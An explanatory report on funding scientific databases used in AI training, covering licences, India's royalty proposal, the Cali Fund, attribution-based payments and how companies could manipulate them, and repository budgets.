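Companies can also pay for data before anyone has collected them. Several drug companies helped fund the genome sequencing of UK Biobank's 500,000 volunteers, and in return they could use the results nine months before all other approved researchers. Nobody had to estimate what the data were worth to a model. The drug companies that trained a shared model on their private protein structures received a share in the model as payment.

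The German institute in the enzyme example can't sell what it has already released under CC BY. It could sell a service instead, such as early access to new entries or a bulk file with regular updates and technical support. Wikimedia does this for Wikipedia, whose text is free. The institute needs no legal right in the data to sell such a service, but a company content with last year's release has no reason to buy it.

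### Licensing as a group

Collective licensing is meant for cases where a user needs material from too many owners to negotiate with each one. The owners authorise one organisation to act for them. It sets a price, sells a single licence covering all their material, deducts its costs and divides the rest among the owners by a formula.

This system is well established for published text. In the United States, the Copyright Clearance Center sells companies an annual licence to copy articles from many publishers, and in 2024 it extended the licence to cover some internal uses of AI. The UK's Copyright Licensing Agency announced in 2025 that it was developing a licence for training generative models. Germany's VG Wort pays researchers for the copying of their books and articles, so a curator who also writes papers may receive a little money.

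There is no comparable organisation for the databases themselves. Collecting societies pool copyrights, but copyright doesn't cover most measurements, and the EU database right is an uncertain substitute. The institutes that might hold rights often publish their data under CC0 or CC BY, so they have nothing left to license. Owners of databases that do charge, like Reaxys, earn more by negotiating on their own. Database owners who agreed on a common price might also face problems under competition law.

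Still, a joint licence would suit the enzyme databases. Developers often merge BRENDA, SABIO-RK and UniProt, and they could sign one contract instead of three if the hosts decided to charge for a merged file. The hosts could also link the measurements to the sequences, which model builders now have to do repeatedly. ELIXIR, a network of European organisations that run biological databases, would be a natural choice to manage the licence, but its members have spent years promoting free access.

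Lawmakers can also let an organisation grant collective licences that cover owners who never joined it. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets member states allow this if the organisation represents many owners in the field and non-members can withdraw. Spain drafted a decree in 2024 to allow this for training general-purpose models, but dropped the plan in January 2025 after creators objected. A more basic problem for databases is that the approach requires an organisation that already represents a large share of the owners.

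A data host could also join the RSL Collective, a non-profit launched in 2025 to negotiate with AI companies on behalf of websites that use Really Simple Licensing. The terms would still depend on crawlers obeying robots.txt.

### Compulsory payment

A government can also let developers train on everything and require them to pay. An Indian government committee proposed this in December 2025 under the slogan "One Nation, One License, One Payment". It rejected both free data mining and voluntary licensing, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025).

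Under a proposal in India, AI developers would get a blanket licence to train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed. Copyright owners could not refuse, but would have a legal right to royalties. A new body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the money for them, as the law firm BananaIP's *Gen AI, Copyrights, and Hybrid Licensing in India* explains. The royalties would depend on developers' revenue and could also cover past training, according to the firm's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*.

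The plan would do more for writers than for the makers of scientific data. It covers copyrighted works, so the enzyme institute could at most claim payment for its curators' comments. If the collective divided the money according to the amount of text, 50,000 short comments would earn almost nothing alongside millions of books and news articles.

India has not adopted the proposal. SpicyIP's *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (2026) criticises it as short-sighted and likely to cause needless litigation, and notes that similar proposals have failed. The committee promised a second paper by February 2026, but in October that paper did not yet exist and the committee had gone quiet, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The Delhi High Court's ruling for OpenAI in July weakened the plan. Thyagarajan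 points out that the committee had left open whether training is already fair dealing. If the court's provisional answer stands, Parliament would have to change the law before developers owed royalties.

Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would also make developers pay for the works they train on, but at the end of 2025 it was still before the lower house. Compulsory payment already works for private copying. In much of the EU, manufacturers pay a levy on devices that people use to make private copies, and collecting societies distribute the money without knowing who copied what. A levy on AI companies could work the same way, and legislators could direct part of it to data repositories even when the data isn't under copyright.

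### The Cali Fund for genetic data

The Cali Fund, part of a UN treaty called the Convention on Biological Diversity, already asks companies to pay for using scientific data, though payment is voluntary. It covers "digital sequence information", such as the DNA sequences of plants, animals and microbes in public databases. Its legal basis is the treaty's recognition that countries have sovereign rights over their natural resources, rather than copyright or the database right. The treaty's members argue that companies that profit from genetic data should share the benefits.

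Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), companies in certain sectors should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue if they benefit, directly or indirectly, from sequence data. The sectors include drugs, cosmetics, plant breeding, biotechnology and artificial intelligence. The rates apply to companies that exceed at least two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Public databases and academic institutions are not expected to pay.

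Suppose a company that sells an enzyme model has $30 million in assets, $60 million in sales and no profit. It exceeds two thresholds, so it should contribute. At 0.1% of revenue it would pay $60,000, but at 1% of profits it would pay nothing. The rules suggest both rates but don't specify which one a company should use.

The Cali Fund opened in February 2025, and its designers had mentioned raising $1 billion a year. By the end of 2025 it had received $1,000, all from the British company TierraViva AI, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *The Cali Fund Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026). By October 2026 payments from two more companies had brought the total to $7,085, and another two had pledged $3,571, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026).

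AFP also reports several reasons companies hold back from paying. A company that pays gets no advantage over competitors that don't, and according to the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet, no country has passed or is discussing a law to encourage payment. Companies want safeguards on how the fund spends the money. They also fear paying twice, because a country might not accept the fund's certificate as proof of payment. A drug industry federation complains that the scheme overlaps with existing law and misunderstands how companies use data to discover medicines. The United States, home to many of the largest AI and drug companies, has never joined the treaty.

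Governments discussed changes at the COP17 biodiversity conference in Armenia, which ended on 31 October 2026. The COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)* lists as an open question whether companies should pay on all their revenue or could choose to pay only on products that use sequence data. A company with $10 billion in revenue, 5% of it from such products, would pay $10 million under the first option or $500,000 under the second. The second option would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because nobody can tell how much of a chatbot's income comes from the DNA sequences in its training data.

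The president's draft decision, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the suggested rates and proposed a working group to report to the next conference, in Quito in 2028. Under the draft, the fund could have made payments before then only if it reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts while the fund was "nearly empty".

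Even a full fund would not directly pay most makers of datasets. The money is meant for conservation, mainly in developing countries, and at least half should support indigenous peoples and local communities. Some could go to biodiversity research or to building databases in poorer countries. Existing databases instead have the extra work of telling users about the fund and asking depositors which country each sample came from. The enzyme institute's data on reaction speeds may not count as sequence information.

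A company's payment to the fund depends on its size and sector, so nobody has to find out which sequences it trained on, a problem that defeats most other schemes. But because the data stay open to everyone, the fund has nothing to withhold from companies that don't pay. It could raise large sums only if governments made payment compulsory.

### Paying by contribution

Some researchers, companies and collecting societies want to pay creators according to how much their work influenced a model's output. The music industry has gone furthest. STIM, Sweden's music collecting society, launched an AI licence in September 2025, and its Canadian counterpart SOCAN announced a partnership with an attribution company in July 2026. No such scheme seems to operate for scientific data.

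Keating, Torp and colleagues argue in *FU-AUTHOR* (November 2026) that these payments would give AI companies a perverse incentive. They show how a company could keep using authors' work while paying them less, even if an independent body calculated the payments honestly.

Their argument relies on the fact that common attribution methods, like influence functions, compare gradients. Once a model has learned a text well, little error remains, so its gradient for that text is small and the text's score tends to fall. A company can therefore lower the authors' scores by training the model further on their work. It can also raise the scores of texts it got for free by making the model partly forget them. More of the money then goes to the free texts, so the company keeps it.

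The team tested this on a small language model with about 11 million weights, trained on 20 old books. They treated five books as free to the company and 15 as belonging to outside authors, and repeated the test with five different divisions of the books. The model continued 200 passages, ten from each book. At five points in each continuation, the team used an attribution method to rank all the training examples and split the payment equally among the top 1,000. At first the outside authors received 72 cents of every dollar, close to the 75 cents expected for 15 of the 20 books.

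| | Authors' share, TRAK method | Authors' share, LoGra method | Accuracy in predicting the authors' text | Continuations matched to the right book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | $0.72 | $0.72 | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| Further training on the authors' books | $0.65 | $0.67 | 60.5% | 82.4% |
| The same, plus mild forgetting of free books | $0.47 | $0.61 | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| The same, plus strong forgetting of free books | $0.26 | $0.60 | 48.4% | 82.1% |

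In the strongest version, the authors lost 62.5% of their income under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra, even though another language model judged that the model's writing resembled their books more closely than before.

The paper assumes that the company keeps the value of the authors' work, but the evidence for this is mixed. The model got better at imitating the books' style but much worse at predicting their text, with accuracy falling from 68% to 48%. That might not matter to a company selling imitations of novels. But customers would buy an enzyme model for its accuracy, so a company whose predictions got this much worse would probably lose more in sales than it saved in fees.

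Keating and colleagues also describe the changes as ordinary steps that a company could defend in public. Further training on valuable data is ordinary, and on its own it cut the authors' income by 7 to 9%. Deliberately making a model forget free data is harder to explain, and a contract could forbid it and let an auditor check the training records. In one respect, the test made it harder to reduce payments than it would be in practice, because the company never saw any attribution scores. A real company would see its bills and could learn what reduces them.

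The team tested only two methods on one tiny model, and they don't claim that every payment scheme based on attribution would fail. They plan to repeat the experiment on models with 8 to 30 billion weights.

The best response to this manipulation is to change the payment rule. The company gains only because it keeps whatever the attribution method assigns to free data. If it had to pay a fixed share of its revenue to the outside makers as a group, it would owe the same amount before and after the manipulation, and the attribution scores would only decide how the makers divided the money. This would remove the main incentive to manipulate the scores, although the company could still favour makers it had links with. A company that barely used outside data would also pay the same share of its revenue as one that depended on it.

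Builders of specialist models could base the payments on Shapley values instead. These directly measure each dataset's effect on accuracy, so a company could not reduce what it owes by shrinking a gradient.

Payment could also give makers perverse incentives. Keating and colleagues cite work in which data suppliers manipulate the scores, for example by submitting examples that are hard for the model to learn. In the enzyme database, a wrong value of 140 would be harder to fit than the correct 14, so a gradient-based scheme might pay more for the error. Shapley values avoid this if the test data are reliable, but they still reward copying. Any scheme would therefore need curators to check the data, and they would have to be paid first.

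### Depositors or the repository?

Suppose AI companies agreed to pay $5 million a year for using the Protein Data Bank. The archive's files are in the public domain, so this would have to be a voluntary payment or a tax. Shared over 230,000 deposited structures, slightly fewer than the archive now holds, it comes to:

$5,000,000 ÷ 230,000 = $21.74, or about $22 per structure

Repeating the experiments would cost roughly $100,000 per structure, so a $22 payment would not persuade anyone to do them. Several people usually share the credit for a structure and would have to split the money. Divided among the more than 60,000 people who have deposited structures, the pool comes to at most $83 each. Someone would have to trace them all, including those who have retired or died, and settle whether the money belongs to them or to their employers. If that cost $30 per person, it would use up $1.8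 million, more than a third of the pool.

Weighting payments by contribution would not help much. Even if half of the money went to a tenth of the structures, their depositors would receive only about $109 per structure.

The same $5 million would cover two thirds of the US data centre's annual budget of about $7.5 million. It would pay for processing nearly 12,000 new structures, at about $420 each. Depositors would also benefit, since they use the archive to solve new structures. The money could then go to the repository, and individual scientists could get credit through a manifest.

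Repositories already depend on public funding, and it can end. The Arabidopsis Information Resource, a database on a small plant that many biologists study, lost its main US government grant in 2013. Its staff set up a non-profit organisation and began selling subscriptions to universities and companies. The database survived, but new data becomes free to everyone only after a year. Public funding avoids that delay and needs no rights, contracts or tracking.

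Money from AI companies also carries risks for a repository. Governments might cut their grants by the same amount. A repository that depended on a few companies might give priority to the data they wanted, or find it hard to object when they asked for early access. A tax on the companies, distributed by public funders, would reduce both risks, though companies would resist it more than a donation.

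| Route | Who pays | Who receives | Basis | Does it pay for AI training on scientific data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct licence | The company that wants the data | The publisher or database owner | Copyright, database right or control of access | Yes, where owners control access |
| Collective licence | Companies, through one organisation | Its members | Mainly copyright | For text; barely for databases |
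| India's blanket licence | Developers | Copyright owners | A proposed right to royalties | No |
| Cali Fund | Companies that use genetic sequences | Mostly conservation and local communities | Countries' rights over natural resources; voluntary | It has collected $7,085 |
| Payment by contribution | Developers | Makers, by calculated share | A contract | No sign of it |
| Public funding | Taxpayers | The repository | Government decisions | It pays for upkeep, regardless of training |

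### The case against charging

Taxpayers have already paid for most public scientific data, and many people think they should not pay again through the price of a drug or a chatbot. This is a good argument against paying a laboratory again for results its grant covered. It is a weaker argument against payments toward the data's upkeep, because the original grants paid for experiments and rarely for decades of curation.

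Fees can also slow research. In the late 1990s the company Celera sequenced the human genome in competition with a public project, and restricted the use of its data until the public project had sequenced the same genes. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams estimated that these restrictions reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20 to 30%. This is some of the best evidence on charging for scientific data. The harm came from restricted access, so a levy that left the data free to use would avoid much of it.

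Most economic studies of AI training look at the whole economy, and AI companies have paid for some of the most prominent ones. Thelle, Tranholm-Mikkelsen and Andersen (2026), in *The TDM equation*, estimate that restricting commercial text and data mining in the EU would put €600 billion a year at risk. Google and CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, commissioned the study. It attributes €275 billion of the total to less powerful AI, €175 billion to slower adoption, and the rest to lost research and AI development in Europe.

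The estimate starts from a prediction that generative AI could add €1.2 trillion a year to the EU economy after ten years. That figure does not account for the growth from other technologies already included in forecasts. Thelle and colleagues estimate annual productivity growth of 0.8%, which falls to about 0.35% once they allow for that growth. They also cite evidence that countries with broader copyright exceptions produce more AI research and start-ups, but these countries may differ in other ways, such as how much they invest in technology.

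Biga, whose study Meta financed, also uses a figure of €1.2 trillion. He estimates that the EU's opt-out system would preserve €942 billion of this by 2035, compared with a system in which developers need permission first, and that opt-outs would cost the remaining €258 billion. Taken literally, these numbers imply that a permission system would eliminate the entire gain, which is hard to believe, since companies could still buy licences or use models trained elsewhere. His argument about transaction costs is more convincing. If every owner can refuse, developers may give up on useful data because they can't reach agreement with everyone.

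Rightholders have also paid for studies. In 2024, CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, commissioned one that estimated generative AI could put 24% of music creators' income at risk by 2028. The estimate assumes that AI music will replace human work on a large scale, and it has little bearing on scientists, who seldom live on royalties.

These studies are a poor guide to whether AI companies should help pay for scientific databases. Thelle and colleagues leave out mining for scientific research, and Biga compares rules for copying, so neither tests a modest levy that leaves the data open. A few million dollars a year would be a large sum for most repositories but negligible next to the billions in these estimates. The studies also count the loss to AI if data became harder to use, but not if its curators ran out of money.
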